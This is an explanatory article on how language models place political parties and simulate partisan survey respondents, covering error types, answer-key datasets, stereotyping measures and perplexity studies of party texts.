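# How language models portray political parties and their supporters outside well-documented democracies

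## What counts as a faithful portrayal of a party, and how it is checked

A large language model is a computer program that learns statistical patterns from large amounts of text and uses them to write replies to questions. People ask chatbots that run on these models, such as ChatGPT and Gemini, where a party stands, what its supporters think and which party suits them. The answers may depend on how much text about the party was available for the model to learn from. Journalists and scholars have published much more online about German or American parties than about parties in most of Africa or the Arab world.

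Suppose a voter in Malawi asks a chatbot, in Chichewa, where a party with two seats in parliament stands on state support for farmers, and the chatbot replies with a fluent paragraph. Researchers need an independent record of the party's position to judge the reply, and to explain a mistake they also need some idea of what information the model lacked. Documentation means the amount of text about a country, party or language that a model is likely to have learned from. Researchers can rarely measure it directly because most companies do not publish their training text, so they use rough proxies such as a country's size or the number of web pages in its language.

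In the Malawian case, the country, the language, the party and the period may each be thinly documented. Chichewa is a less-resourced language, meaning that it has little digital text relative to its number of speakers. The party may be so small that nobody writes much about it, even where the press follows its larger rivals closely. The period may be too recent for the model's training text to include it.

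These are easy to confuse because they usually occur together, but they can also occur separately. Iceland has a small language, but its parties are well recorded. According to Party Facts, a database that links records on parties from many datasets, political scientists have coded the election programmes of 20 of them. Mozambique gets little coverage, but its official language, Portuguese, has an enormous written record. Japan and South Korea both have large national presses, yet in a pilot for *Knowing Which, Not How Much*, Attia and Chudziak (2026) found that models' knowledge of minor parties there was thin and unreliable, and therefore limited their study to the four largest parties in each country. In Germany, recency can be the problem. *The 2024 Chapel Hill Expert Survey on political party positioning in Europe* (Rovny, Polk and colleagues, 2025) describes the new Bündnis Sahra Wagenknecht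 as a breakaway from an established left party, with far-right positions on cultural questions. A model whose training text ended before the party was founded would have no information about it in any language.

A study can tell these causes apart only if it changes one and holds the others fixed, for instance by asking a model about the same Malawian party in Chichewa and in English. Comparing Malawi with Germany changes several at once, along with factors unrelated to text, such as how stable the parties are.

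### Four kinds of error

A party's position is where it stands on an issue or on a scale such as left to right. If two parties, A and B, have true positions of 4 and 6 on a scale from 0 (far left) to 10 (far right), a model can get those positions wrong in several ways.

| Model's answers for A and B | Kind of error | Average error | Gap between the parties (truth: 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 8 | Exaggeration | 2 | 6 |
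| 4.5 and 5.5 | Compression | 0.5 | 1 |
| 6 and 4 | Misattribution | 2 | 2, in the wrong order |
| 4 and no answer | Omission | 0 for A, none for B | none |

Exaggeration portrays groups as more different than they are, and compression portrays them as less different. Misattribution gives a party a position that belongs to another party or to none. Omission leaves out a party that belongs in the answer. The same terms apply to supporters. For example, if 60% of left-wing voters and 40% of right-wing voters favour a tax, a model exaggerates when it portrays every left-wing voter as for the tax and every right-wing voter as against it.

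The exaggerated and swapped answers both have an average error of 2 points, but the swapped answer could lead a voter to choose the wrong party. A voter who relied on the exaggerated answer would think the parties more radical than they are but would still pick the nearer one. If a study reports only the average error, readers can't tell which kind of error occurred. Correlation doesn't measure how far apart the answers are, so over a longer list of parties, exaggerated and compressed answers can both correlate perfectly with the truth.

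Political scientists met the same problem earlier with human raters, and they have a compact way of writing it down. De la Cerda, Bakker and colleagues (2025), in *A Global Scale of Economic Left-Right Party Positions*, use a model that dates from 1977:

answer = shift + stretch × true position + random error

Measured from the midpoint of the scale, A is at −1 and B is at +1. The exaggerated answers are then −3 and +3, which gives a shift of 0 and a stretch of 3. The compressed answers have a stretch of 0.5, and the swapped answers have a stretch of −1, which indicates a reversed scale. The formula also covers a case that is not in the table, answers of 6 and 8, which have a stretch of 1 and a shift of 2. Both parties are too far to the right, so their placement (how high each one is on the scale) is wrong, but their ordering (which one is higher) and the distance between them are correct.

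A simple check for exaggeration is to divide the spread of the model's scores across parties by the spread in the outside record. *How Green Is Your Manifesto?* (2026) reports this ratio for a group of models that scored 25 parties in the 2024 European elections on two scales of environmental and climate policy. The ratios were 1.01 and 1.15, so the models spread the parties about as widely as human experts on one scale and somewhat more widely on the other. The models were given the manifestos, so these figures reflect how they read the texts rather than what they recalled about the parties. Random error can raise the ratio even when a model has no tendency to exaggerate, and the swapped answer in the example above passes with a ratio of exactly 1.

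Omissions also need care in scoring. Gara (2026), in *The Model as One Rater Among Several*, argues that a blank should not be scored as zero. His scale runs from −10 to +10, so entering zero for a missing answer records the party as centrist. The same mistake on the 0 to 10 scale would give B a 5 instead of "no answer", and an omission would look like compression. Some blanks are correct because the question does not apply to the party. One of Gara's examples is the question of how far a Jewish-Israeli party favours pan-Arab solidarity.

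### The answer keys

Researchers score a model against an outside record, called an answer key. For supporters' opinions, the key is normally a survey that also asks respondents which party they back. For the parties, researchers mostly rely on coded election programmes or the judgement of political scientists, and sometimes on where voters place the parties. *Measuring the Ideology of Political Parties Worldwide* (Lavallée, Marx and colleagues, 2025) merges 18 datasets into one, and its counts show roughly how much the main ones cover.

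| Source | What it records | Countries | Parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifesto Project | Share of a programme given to each issue | 66 | 1,319 |
| Chapel Hill survey, Europe | Experts' placements | 39 | 562 |
| Chapel Hill survey, Latin America | Experts' placements | 12 | 97 |
| V-Party | Experts' placements | 166 | 1,790 |
| Global Party Survey | Experts' placements | 163 | 1,005 |

The Manifesto Project, which grew out of a research group of the late 1970s, treats an election programme as a party's authoritative statement of policy (Lehmann, Franzmann et al., *Manifesto Project Dataset*, 2024). Trained coders split each programme into short statements and assign each statement to one policy category from a fixed list. The project then publishes the percentage of the programme that falls in each category. This measures salience, meaning how much attention a party gives an issue, whatever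 its stance on it. According to Lavallée and colleagues, the founders chose to measure salience because their theory held that parties compete by stressing different issues and seldom by taking opposite sides on the same one.

Two-thirds of the world's countries are absent. In the list that Party Facts took from the 2023 release, South Africa is the only African country and no Arab country appears. East, South and South-East Asia are represented only by Japan, South Korea and two parties from Sri Lanka.

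To get from salience to a left–right position, researchers count statements that lean right and statements that lean left. A common formula is

score = log [(right statements + 0.5) / (left statements + 0.5)]

which gives 0 when the two counts are equal. Ecker, Jenny and colleagues (2021), in *How and why party position estimates from manifestos, expert, and party elite surveys diverge*, compared such scores with experts' placements and with the positions that members of parliament gave for themselves, for about 130 parties in 17 countries of the European Union. The manifesto scores drew parties at both ends of the spectrum towards the centre.

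Coder error is one likely reason, because it pulls the scores of one-sided programmes toward the centre. If a party writes 90 right-leaning statements and 10 left-leaning ones, and coders put one statement in ten on the wrong side, they will count 82 and 18, and the score will drop from 2.15 to 1.50. The score of a party with 50 of each won't change, because the mistakes cancel. Strategy may add to the effect, since parties have reason to sound moderate in programmes written to win votes. Where the project had no programme to code and estimated a score instead, Ecker and colleagues found that the distance from the parliamentarians' answers grew by about 12 points on a 100-point scale.

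Category names can also mislead. Attia and Chudziak give the example of "Economic Goals", which covers only general economic statements that fit no more specific category. A party with a detailed economic programme therefore scores low on it, even though the name suggests a measure of how much a party cares about the economy. The models they tested confidently rated it a core priority for such parties. These answers are hard to count as mistakes about the parties, because the label does not match the coding rule. Attia and Chudziak left the category out of their main results.

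In an **expert survey**, political scientists place parties on scales and the organisers combine their answers, usually as an average. For the 2024 Chapel Hill survey, Rovny and colleagues collected placements of 279 party leaderships in 31 countries from 609 political scientists, or about 20 per country. Luxembourg was left out because too few experts replied. V-Party, from the Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem) project, covers most of the world but with fewer experts per country. According to QoG, a data catalogue at the University of Gothenburg, 665 experts rated parties in 169 countries for the first version, or about four per country, and they generally coded only parties with more than 5% of the vote. The Malawian party with two seats would probably fall below that threshold. V-Party's download page, V-Dem's *Country-Party-Date* (2022), still offers a version from February 2022, which lacks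 any party founded since then.

Experts can themselves distort party placements. To measure this, De la Cerda and colleagues asked Chapel Hill experts in 48 countries to place three invented parties, each described in two or three sentences, alongside the real ones. Everyone read the same descriptions, so differences in the placements had to come from the experts. Latin American experts placed parties too far right by 11% of the typical spread between parties, and North American experts placed them too far left by 17%. Israeli experts placed parties further apart than they were, with a stretch factor of 1.17. These effects are small, and raw and corrected scores correlated at 0.992. The 48 countries are in Europe and the Americas, plus Australia and Israel, so the study doesn't show whether expert placements are as reliable in Africa or most of Asia. An older worldwide survey did less well,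 according to an analysis cited by De la Cerda and colleagues, which found that almost 16% of the survey's experts let their own ideology influence their answers.

Ecker and colleagues found that experts' left–right placements were further from parliamentarians' own placements in Central and Eastern Europe than in the West, by about 3 points out of 100. The number of experts made no detectable difference to the distance between the two sets of placements, but that distance was about 8 points smaller when experts fully agreed than when they placed parties at random.

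Some election surveys ask voters to place parties on a left-right scale. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) uses these placements, taken from the True European Voter surveys, as one of three reference measures for European parties, alongside the Manifesto Project and Chapel Hill. Voters' placements record a party's public image, which may lag behind its programme. Voters also tend to use the scale differently depending on their own position. Someone on the far left, for example, may place every party further to the right than other voters would. Lavallée and colleagues left voter surveys out of their worldwide dataset because such surveys exist mainly for a limited set of countries.

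The sources disagree partly because of error and partly because they record different things. On the left–right scale, Ecker and colleagues measured an agreement of 0.87 between experts and parliamentarians, but only 0.36 between manifestos and parliamentarians. Their coefficient penalises both scatter and systematic displacement. The plain correlation for manifestos was 0.63, so a good part of the shortfall came from the pull of manifesto scores towards the centre, which a correlation does not register. On European integration, agreement with parliamentarians was similar for experts (0.60) and manifestos (0.56). The study treated the parliamentarians as a third source with different faults, not as the truth.

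Lavallée and colleagues are more optimistic, finding that a party's position on the left–right scale tends to be nearly the same across their sources. But they converted the manifesto data into positions by fitting them to expert surveys, so some of this agreement results from their method.

The choice of answer key can change how a model is judged. Suppose parties A and B are truly at 4 and 6, but the key places them at 4.5 and 5.5. A model that gives the true positions would appear to exaggerate the gap by doubling it, but would score perfectly against an accurate expert survey. This matters in practice because, as Attia and Chudziak note from earlier work, models that place parties from their names agree more closely with experts than with coded manifestos.

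### Countries without a key

Countries with little text about their parties usually have no answer key either. Producing a key takes money and either published programmes or specialists, and a lack of these also limits how much text there is. Attia and Chudziak observe that models are tested where somebody has paid for a key. They chose Japan and South Korea because no other non-Western Asian democracies had enough coded elections. Gara makes the same point about the Middle East and North Africa, where many important actors never publish a manifesto or contest a competitive election. Rovny and colleagues add that the Chapel Hill survey is still the standard benchmark for placing parties with language models, and most of the countries it covers are in Europe.

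The effect of thin documentation is therefore hardest to measure in the countries where it should be largest. A test that finds no decline between Germany and Romania compares two countries with plenty of text, so extending its result to Malawi would be a mistake. If a key exists for a less covered country, it may rest on four experts instead of twenty. When a model agrees less with such a key, either the model or the key may be less accurate, and it is impossible to determine which from the score alone.

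Researchers have used Wikipedia's party labels as a substitute because they cover more parties than the Manifesto Project, with 2,702 in the dataset of Lavallée and colleagues. But language models are usually trained on Wikipedia, so a model that matches its labels may have memorised them. The Chapel Hill data carry a smaller risk of the same kind, because anyone can download them for free. Another substitute is to check whether several models agree. This measures reliability, but the voter in Malawi needs validity, meaning answers that match the truth. Gara found that nine models agreed closely about Middle Eastern parties, but warns that models with overlapping training text can share a mistake that no statistic computed from the models alone will reveal. Human coders who know the region could reveal it, but he has not yet recruited them.

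### Answering from training and answering from search

One of the two ways a chatbot can produce a reply is by drawing on what it learned in training. During training, a model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of a text, and after each attempt the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to improve the prediction. An answer produced this way depends on what the weights retain about a party. The model has no stored pages to consult and no information about events after its training text ends. Researchers test this knowledge with a name-only question, which gives the model a party's name but no text by the party.

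With web search, the system sends a query to a search engine, copies passages from the results into the prompt, and has the model write its answer from them. Putting relevant facts or documents in the prompt is called grounding. Grounding can fill gaps in training, especially for recent events, and its effect can be large. In a small pilot by Gara, giving one model the source documents changed its scores more than switching to a different model did. But search also depends on how well a party is documented. A party with little press coverage may have a single web page, or only pages its opponents wrote, and a query in Chichewa may bring up different pages from a query in English. The model can also misread what it finds.

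The distinction limits what a study can show. A test that supplies the manifesto provides little evidence of whether models know the party, though it may reveal that they are weak in the language the manifesto is written in. A test with search switched off may understate the quality of the answers a voter gets from a chatbot that uses search.

### What thin documentation might do

When a model must rely on its training data and a party's name appears there only a few times, the model could make up for the missing information in several ways, which lead to different errors.

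A language model may fall back on a stereotype. If it has learned only that a party calls itself socialist, it may give the party the positions of a textbook socialist party, so that a moderate party at 4 on a left-right scale is placed at 2. Across a whole party system, this exaggerates the differences between parties.

A model may also apply a foreign template, the pattern of a well-documented country, to a country where it does not hold. The older account of Western Europe's radical right paired strict views on immigration with free-market economics, yet Rovny and colleagues find that Fidesz in Hungary and Law and Justice in Poland lean left on the economy. A model that applied the older Western pattern to either party would misattribute its position, placing it on the wrong side of the economic scale. Gara suspects something similar for the Middle East, where the models' shared picture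 of the parties may come from English-language media.

Guessing the middle of the scale would produce compression. This is a sensible strategy for anyone who knows nothing about a party, because if every position from 0 to 10 is equally likely, an answer of 5 is wrong by 2.5 points on average, compared with 3.3 for a random guess. A model that did this for every party in a country would make them look nearly identical, and its average error might still seem acceptable.

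The model may also decline to answer, which leaves the party out. How often this happens depends on the model and on the instructions. Attia and Chudziak told seven models to say when they were not confident of knowing a party's platform. One model declined more than half the questions about individual parties, while most of the others rarely declined.

Models may portray parties with little written about them as accurately as well-documented ones. One accurate encyclopedia entry may be enough to show roughly where a party stands, and more text doesn't always help, because parties that attract constant commentary also attract caricature. A model trained on thousands of polemics about American Republicans and Democrats could exaggerate the differences between them more than it does for two Malawian parties that barely appear in its training data.

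## Exaggerated group differences in survey simulations

The Republican and Democratic parties are probably the most written about in the world. If thin documentation makes language models exaggerate group differences, the exaggeration should be smallest for these two parties. A measure of exaggeration for a party in Malawi means little without the American figure for comparison.

Most of the American evidence comes from survey simulations, in which researchers give a model a questionnaire that real people have answered and compare the model's answers with theirs. Some researchers ask the model where a party stands. Others use persona prompting, telling the model to answer as a person with given traits, such as a 45-year-old woman who votes Republican.

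### How a minority view becomes a stereotype

Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics*, borrow an explanation from research on human stereotypes. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued in the 1970s that people judge a trait typical of a group when it sets the group apart, even if few members have it. The economist Pedro Bordalo and colleagues later expressed this as a ratio:

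representativeness of a trait = share of the group with the trait / share of the comparison group with the trait

Suppose that 20% of party A's supporters and 5% of party B's want to abolish income tax, a ratio of 4. Suppose also that 60% of A's supporters and 50% of B's want more police, a ratio of 1.2. Someone who relies on the ratio will remember A as the party that wants to abolish income tax, although four in five of its supporters do not, and will overlook that most of them want more police. The stereotype has some basis in fact, because the tax view is more common in A.

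Whether a view looks typical of a party's supporters depends on which other party they are compared with. If 40% of a third party's supporters want to abolish income tax, compared with 20% of A's, the ratio for A against that party is 0.5, and the view no longer looks typical of A. Each big American party has one obvious rival to compare it with, but in a country with eight parties, each can be compared with seven others.

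Models may learn to exaggerate group differences from their training text, since writers tend to mention what distinguishes a party and leave out what it shares with its rivals.

### Where models place the American parties

Jeoung and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini Pro, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. They used ten policy questions from the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey that asks respondents to place themselves and each party on a scale, usually from 1 to 7. The models were asked to place the parties, and answered each question 20 times. A second test used a questionnaire on moral values that 716 Republicans and Democrats had completed.

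To measure exaggeration, the researchers used a coefficient called γ (gamma):

model's placement of Republicans = Republicans' average + γ × (Republicans' average − Democrats' average)

γ is 0 when the model's answer matches the supporters' average and 1 when it overshoots that average by the full distance between the two groups. On a health insurance scale from 1 (government plan) to 7 (private insurance), Republicans placed themselves at 4.9 on average and Democrats at 3.1. GPT-3.5 put the Republican Party at 6.9, which is 2.0 points past the Republicans' own average. The groups are 1.8 points apart, so γ is 1.1.

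Averaged over the policy questions, γ ranged from 0.59 for Llama 3 to 1.66 for GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro. Human respondents who placed the parties also exaggerated, but less (γ = 0.44). On the moral questionnaire, most models had lower values, and Llama 3 placed Republicans too close to Democrats (γ = −0.33).

On the nine questions with seven-point scales, Republican and Democratic supporters were 1.1 points apart on average. Human respondents placed the parties 1.5 points apart, while GPT-3.5 placed them 3.7 points apart. GPT-3.5 placed the Republicans 1.5 points to the right of their supporters and the Democrats 1.0 point to the left of theirs. GPT-4 placed the Democrats about 1.5 points too far left and the Republicans about 0.5 points too far right.

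These figures probably overstate the error. A party can be more extreme than its average supporter, so some of the distance may be correct. Respondents' placements of the parties are a fairer benchmark, but the gap between the parties was still more than twice as wide in GPT-3.5's answers. The survey averages also pool many years, including decades when the two parties were closer together, while a model given no date probably describes the parties of recent years.

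The evidence that representativeness causes the exaggeration is weaker. On defence spending, the most common Republican answer was 4, but the most distinctive was 6, which Republicans chose 2.4 times as often as Democrats. GPT-3.5 overshot the Republican average by 2.0 points. It overshot by only 0.9 on the liberal–conservative scale, where 6 was both the most common answer and the most distinctive. The three other models in this comparison showed the same pattern, but the pattern rests on only two questions. Jeoung and colleagues also calculated a coefficient for the effect of distinctive answers across all the questions. By construction, this coefficient is positive whenever a model overshoots, whatever the reason, so it can't confirm that representativeness is the cause.

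They then tried three changes to the prompt: warning the model about the heuristic, asking it to give reasons, and showing it its first answer and asking it to revise. They measured the effects with another measure, κ (kappa), which divides the model's own ratio for the most distinctive answer by the share of real supporters who gave that answer. On the policy questions, κ fell from 115 to between 25 and 33 for GPT-4, and by 40% to 73% for Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro. Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 started at about 11, already below the survey respondents' 18, and changed little, except that the warning raised Llama 3 to 17.

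A lower κ does not necessarily mean a more accurate portrayal. If a model answers 5 for Republicans and 3 for Democrats in all 20 runs, the ratio is 21 after the small correction that avoids dividing by zero. It is also 21 if the model answers 7 and 1 every time. The measure depends heavily on how often a model repeats itself, so the remedies may have made the answers more varied without bringing the parties closer to their true positions.

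Some of the exaggeration may also come from training on human feedback rather than from how much text exists. In a small comparison, Llama 2 exaggerated some Republican positions more after its developers trained it this way to work as a chatbot.

### How much a person's group explains

In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) used four models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two sizes of Llama 3) to simulate individual survey respondents. They gave the models real respondents' profiles and asked for either the person's answer or the probability of each possible answer. The American profiles came from the General Social Survey of 2016 to 2024 and included political views and party. Profiles from 63 countries came from the World Values Survey and listed age, sex, education, type of settlement and country, but not party. The study used ten questions for the American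 profiles and 16 for the World Values Survey profiles.

Their stereotyping index starts from a standard statistic, η² (eta squared), the share of the variation in answers that group membership explains:

η² = variance between groups / (variance between groups + variance within groups)

stereotyping index = η² in the model's answers − η² in people's answers

η² is the share of variation in answers that a person's group explains, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). In the General Social Survey, political views explain about 10% of the variation in whether people agree that men should earn the money while women look after the home. In the models' answers they explain 60 to 69%, so the index is between 0.5 and 0.6. For confidence in banks, political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in people's answers and up to 67% in the models'.

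These are extreme cases. The median index across questions and groupings was between 0.03 and 0.10, depending on the model and the prompt. Some of that may be noise, because Chen and colleagues compared the full human survey with only about 100 simulated respondents per question. With seven political categories and 100 respondents, chance differences alone explain about 6% of the variation on average, far less than the 60% in the extreme cases.

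More capable models did no better. When asked for probabilities, Sonnet 4.6 had a median index of 0.10 on the American survey, compared with 0.06 for the smaller Haiku 4.5. None of the four models predicted individual Americans' answers better than looking up the most common answer among people with similar traits.

A positive index for country means the model's answers depend more on the persona's country than people's answers depend on theirs. For the World Values Survey, Chen and colleagues report that when grouping by country, three of the models had an index reliably above zero in nearly all of 32 combinations. They call these question–country combinations, but 16 questions and 63 countries cannot yield 32, so the number more likely refers to 16 questions under two groupings.

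**Chen and colleagues did not test whether the index is larger for less-documented countries.** They used country only to define the groups, so each question has a single index for all the countries together. Their sample is also too small to support separate figures for each country. It contains 1,458 respondent-question pairs, or about 23 per country, which leaves one or two people per question in each.

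Comparing the two surveys does not fill this gap. When the models gave single answers, the median index was higher on the World Values Survey for all four models, most clearly for the larger Llama (0.14 against 0.05). With the probability prompt, though, both Claude models had almost the same index on the two surveys. Predictions of individual answers were much worse on the World Values Survey, falling 11 to 22 points below the simple lookup. This could reflect a decline outside the United States, but many of the survey's questions use ten-point scales, which make it harder to predict the exact answer, and the lookup could draw on real answers from each country.

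### Flattened groups and exaggerated differences

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) report in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* that models flatten groups. They compared four models with 3,200 human participants across 16 demographic identities, and urge caution about replacing participants with models when identity matters to the task. Chen and colleagues describe their own result as the opposite of flattening.

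The two sides partly use one word for different things. Chen and colleagues mean that differences between groups disappear, while Wang and colleagues mean that variety within a group is lost. A model can make all Republicans sound alike and all Democrats sound alike, and still exaggerate the differences between the two groups.

The stereotyping index does not separate these errors. In this invented example, two parties have equal numbers of supporters:

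| Source of the answers | Gap between party averages | Variance within each party | Share explained by party |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2 | 3 | 25% |
| Model with a wider gap | 4 | 3 | 57% |
| Model with less variety | 2 | 0.75 | 57% |

Both models have an index of 0.32, but only the one with the wider gap between party averages exaggerates the difference between the parties. The other gets the averages right but makes each party's supporters too similar to one another.

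Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, measured the gap and the variety separately, using newer models and three American surveys. Their personas included party and ideology. These are the results for an online survey on climate, taxes and other policies, where 1 would match the human respondents:

| Model | Gap between parties | Spread within parties | Share explained by party |
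|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 1.84 | 0.91 | 3.18 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 1.76 | 0.56 | 4.30 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.23 | 0.41 | 7.56 |

All three models made both errors. Qwen and Gemma widened the gap by similar amounts, but Gemma's simulated partisans were more alike, so party explained more of the variation in its answers. GPT-6.1 Sol was the most extreme on every measure. It answered all of a persona's questions at once, which may have made the answers more consistent. Across the three surveys, the models' gap between the parties was 1.4 to 2.2 times the real one. Bang and colleagues also compared separate samples of real people and found that the party gaps differed by less than 10%, so sampling noise does not explain the models' wider gaps.

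That range is the best available baseline for simulated supporters of well-documented parties. A model that doubles the gap between two parties in a less-documented country does no worse than models do with Republicans and Democrats.

The baseline does not hold for every model and prompt. *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (Kang, Moon and colleagues, 2025) simulated American partisans' views of each other, including how willing each party's members are to break democratic rules. In the human data, Democrats' suspicion of Republicans exceeded what Republicans said about their own side by 0.445. GPT-4o, working from detailed life stories, reproduced this gap almost exactly (0.460). But its answers varied so little that the standardised difference (the gap divided by the spread of the answers) was 3.6, compared with 1.9 in the human data, which is the same pattern as in the third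 row of the invented example.

Kang and colleagues also tested models that had not gone through chatbot training, and found that these understated group differences. When Americans rated the two parties on traits such as honesty and intelligence, the gap between a party's own supporters and its opponents was about 1.6 points. With short demographic profiles, these models produced gaps of between 0.05 and 0.69 points. The parties were equally well documented in both cases, so whether simulations exaggerate or understate differences can depend on the model and the prompt.

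When simulated surveys exaggerate a difference between groups, they usually still get its direction right. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, a test with preregistered predictions, found that simulated respondents varied too little.

Even so, the simulated answers in this 2026 study predicted which questions would divide groups, and in which direction, for three of the four kinds of group tested.

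Bang and colleagues tried the usual remedies for uniform answers, such as raising the randomness setting, telling the model that real people hold mixed views, or adding a life story. With Qwen, these made the simulated respondents unstable. When asked again, they moved 15 to 18% of their answers to the other side of the scale's midpoint, compared with 8% for real respondents asked ten days apart. The researchers got better results by giving each persona lasting disagreements with its own party on particular issues, then adjusting the answers to match published polls of each party's supporters. This adjustment removes the excess gap between the parties, but it needs polls broken down by party, which are likely to be scarce in poorly documented countries.

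### A European comparison

Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, built 14,000 personas from the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries. Each persona listed a real respondent's country, circumstances and personal values, but no party. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini answered 15 questions in English on topics such as trust, immigration and climate change.

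The persona explained 2.4 to 3.2 times as much variation in the models' answers as in people's, with both measured as a share of the variance in people's answers. As in the American studies, the models' answers also varied too little on some questions. GPT-5-mini answered "quite interested" in politics for 89% of personas, while 33% of the real respondents chose that answer. But on whether children should learn obedience, both models' answers varied more than people's, and the extra variation followed the persona.

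These ratios cannot show whether exaggeration is worse in Europe than in the United States, because they combine 31 traits, while Bang and colleagues' figures cover only party. The main results also pool the 28 countries, so they do not compare well-documented countries with less-documented ones.

The models differed in how much weight they gave to country. Country accounted for 6.0% of the total variation among real people, compared with 8.7% for Gemini, which overstated the differences between countries, and 3.7% for GPT-5-mini, which understated them. GPT-5-mini relied mostly on the persona's stated values, so it tended to give similar answers for two European personas with the same values, even where their countries' publics disagree.

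## How well models predict parties' own texts

In *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, Lerner and Yvon (2026) measured how well ten models predicted the parties' own texts, word by word. A model trained on little text by or about a party should predict that party's texts poorly, so the method might detect thin documentation without asking the model about the party. Simulated surveys instead score a model's answers, which depend on the wording of the prompt and on the training that turned the model into a chatbot.

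The ten models form five pairs from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 families. Each pair has a base model, trained only to predict text, and an instruction-tuned version, which the developer trained further to follow requests. The texts cover 37 languages and include election programmes from the Manifesto Project, debates in national parliaments and speeches in the European Parliament.

### The cost of a text in bits

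A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. The score of the token that actually comes next is −log₂ of its probability, measured in bits. The score is 1 bit for a probability of 1/2, 3 bits for 1/8, and about 10 bits for 1/1,000. Bits also measure the size of a compressed file. A program that uses the model to compress text can give short codes to tokens with high probability, but this leaves only long codes for the rest, so text that the model predicts poorly makes a larger file.

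cost of a text = sum of −log₂ P(token, given the tokens before it)

perplexity = 2^(cost / number of tokens)

bits per character = cost / number of characters

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4 to the four tokens of a text. Encoding the text takes 1 + 2 + 3 + 2 = 8 bits, or 2 bits per token, so its perplexity is 4. The model's average uncertainty is the same as for a choice among four equally likely tokens. If the text has 20 characters, encoding it takes 0.4 bits per character.

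Perplexity can't be compared fairly between models that split text into tokens differently. Bits per character avoids that problem but depends on spelling. The same word for a coup has three letters in Czech (*puč*) and six in German (*Putsch*), so if a model needs the same number of bits to predict the word in both languages, its bits per character will be half as high in German.

Length also matters, because a token is easier to predict when more text comes before it. *What Makes Pre-trained Language Models Better Zero-shot Learners?* (2022) gives the example of a short Chinese sentence whose perplexity falls from 17.21 to 5.85 when a long run of nonsense words is added in front. A party that writes long sentences would therefore seem more predictable than one that writes short ones. To prevent this, Lerner and Yvon sorted the programmes and national debates into 100 length classes and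 sampled them so that the parties in each language had a similar mix of lengths.

### Differences between parties

In most languages, some parties' texts took more bits per character to predict than others', and the difference was larger than chance would explain. This was true of both programmes and debates. The exceptions included the Icelandic and Ukrainian programmes, for which the matching left only 63 texts per party and, in Ukrainian, only two parties. Samples this small could easily miss a real difference, so these results don't show that the models predict the parties within each language equally well.

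The English sample has 21,387 texts, so even a very small difference could be statistically significant. Its 49 parties must also come from several countries, so some of the variation may come from differences in how people write in different countries.

To find out which parties fared worst, Lerner and Yvon grouped them into five families and ranked the families in each of ten languages, including German, Hebrew, Portuguese and Swedish. The family with the costliest texts got 0 points and the one with the cheapest got 4. These are the averages over the ten languages:

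| Party family | Lowest and highest score among the ten models |
|---|---|
| Social democratic | 3.0 to 3.3 |
| Conservative | 2.4 to 3.1 |
| Socialist and other left | 1.5 to 2.2 |
| Liberal | 1.5 to 2.0 |
| Nationalist and radical right | 0.4 to 0.8 |

If all party families were treated equally, each would score 2.0. For every model, nationalist programmes came last or nearly last in most languages. The scores do not measure the margin, because a family that loses narrowly in every language scores the same as one that loses heavily.

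### Nine Portuguese parties

Lerner and Yvon report separate figures for each party only for Portuguese. The table gives the average number of bits per text for the base version of the largest model, Llama 3.1 70B. Speeches and programmes have different lengths, so only figures in the same column are comparable.

| Party | Speeches | Programmes |
|---|---|---|
| Bloco de Esquerda (radical left) | 574 | 125 |
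| Partido Comunista Português (communist) | 539 | 120 |
| Partido Socialista (centre-left) | 521 | 117 |
| Partido Social Democrata (centre-right) | 556 | 126 |
| Livre (green left) | 598 | 122 |
| Pessoas-Animais-Natureza (animal rights and environment) | 570 | 113 |
| CDS – Partido Popular (conservative) | 596 | 124 |
| Iniciativa Liberal (liberal) | 579 | 127 |
| Chega (far right) | 592 | 141 |

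Lerner and Yvon conclude that models predict Bloco de Esquerda and Chega worst in both programmes and speeches, and the Partido Socialista best, but their figures only partly support this. All ten models predicted Chega's programmes worst, and the prediction error in the table was 11% higher than for the next party. For speeches, seven models predicted Livre worst and three predicted Chega worst. Four predicted the conservative CDS no better than Chega. Bloco's speeches were the fifth hardest to predict among the nine parties for nine of the models, and ranked as easier still for the tenth.

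The texts that the models predicted best don't fit the summary well either. Four models predicted the Communists' speeches better than the Socialists', and all ten predicted the programmes of Pessoas-Animais-Natureza, a small party, best or tied for best.

Differences between the texts are a more likely explanation for this pattern than thin documentation. The amount of training data about Livre is the same whether a model is predicting a speech or a programme, yet Livre's speeches were usually the hardest to predict, while its programmes were always among the four easiest. A small party's speeches, for instance, come from a handful of people, whose personal habits of speech will affect the average.

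### The European Parliament and translation

The European Parliament's speeches from 2009 to 2011 exist in 21 languages, so the models were tested on the same sentences in each. For the base Llama 3.1 70B, perplexity was lowest for the two largest groups, the Socialists and Democrats (17.7) and the centre-right European People's Party (17.8), and highest for members who belonged to no group (21.7). Perplexity is an exponential measure, so the gap is smaller than it looks, at about 7% in bits per token.

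Neither nationalism nor group size explains which groups were harder to predict. Europe of Freedom and Democracy, a small Eurosceptic group on the right, had a perplexity of 17.9, almost the same as the two largest groups. The Greens (21.0) and the Liberals (20.6), who were the third-largest group, were harder to predict than the radical left (19.7). This comparison used the whole test set without matching for length, which may have affected the ranking.

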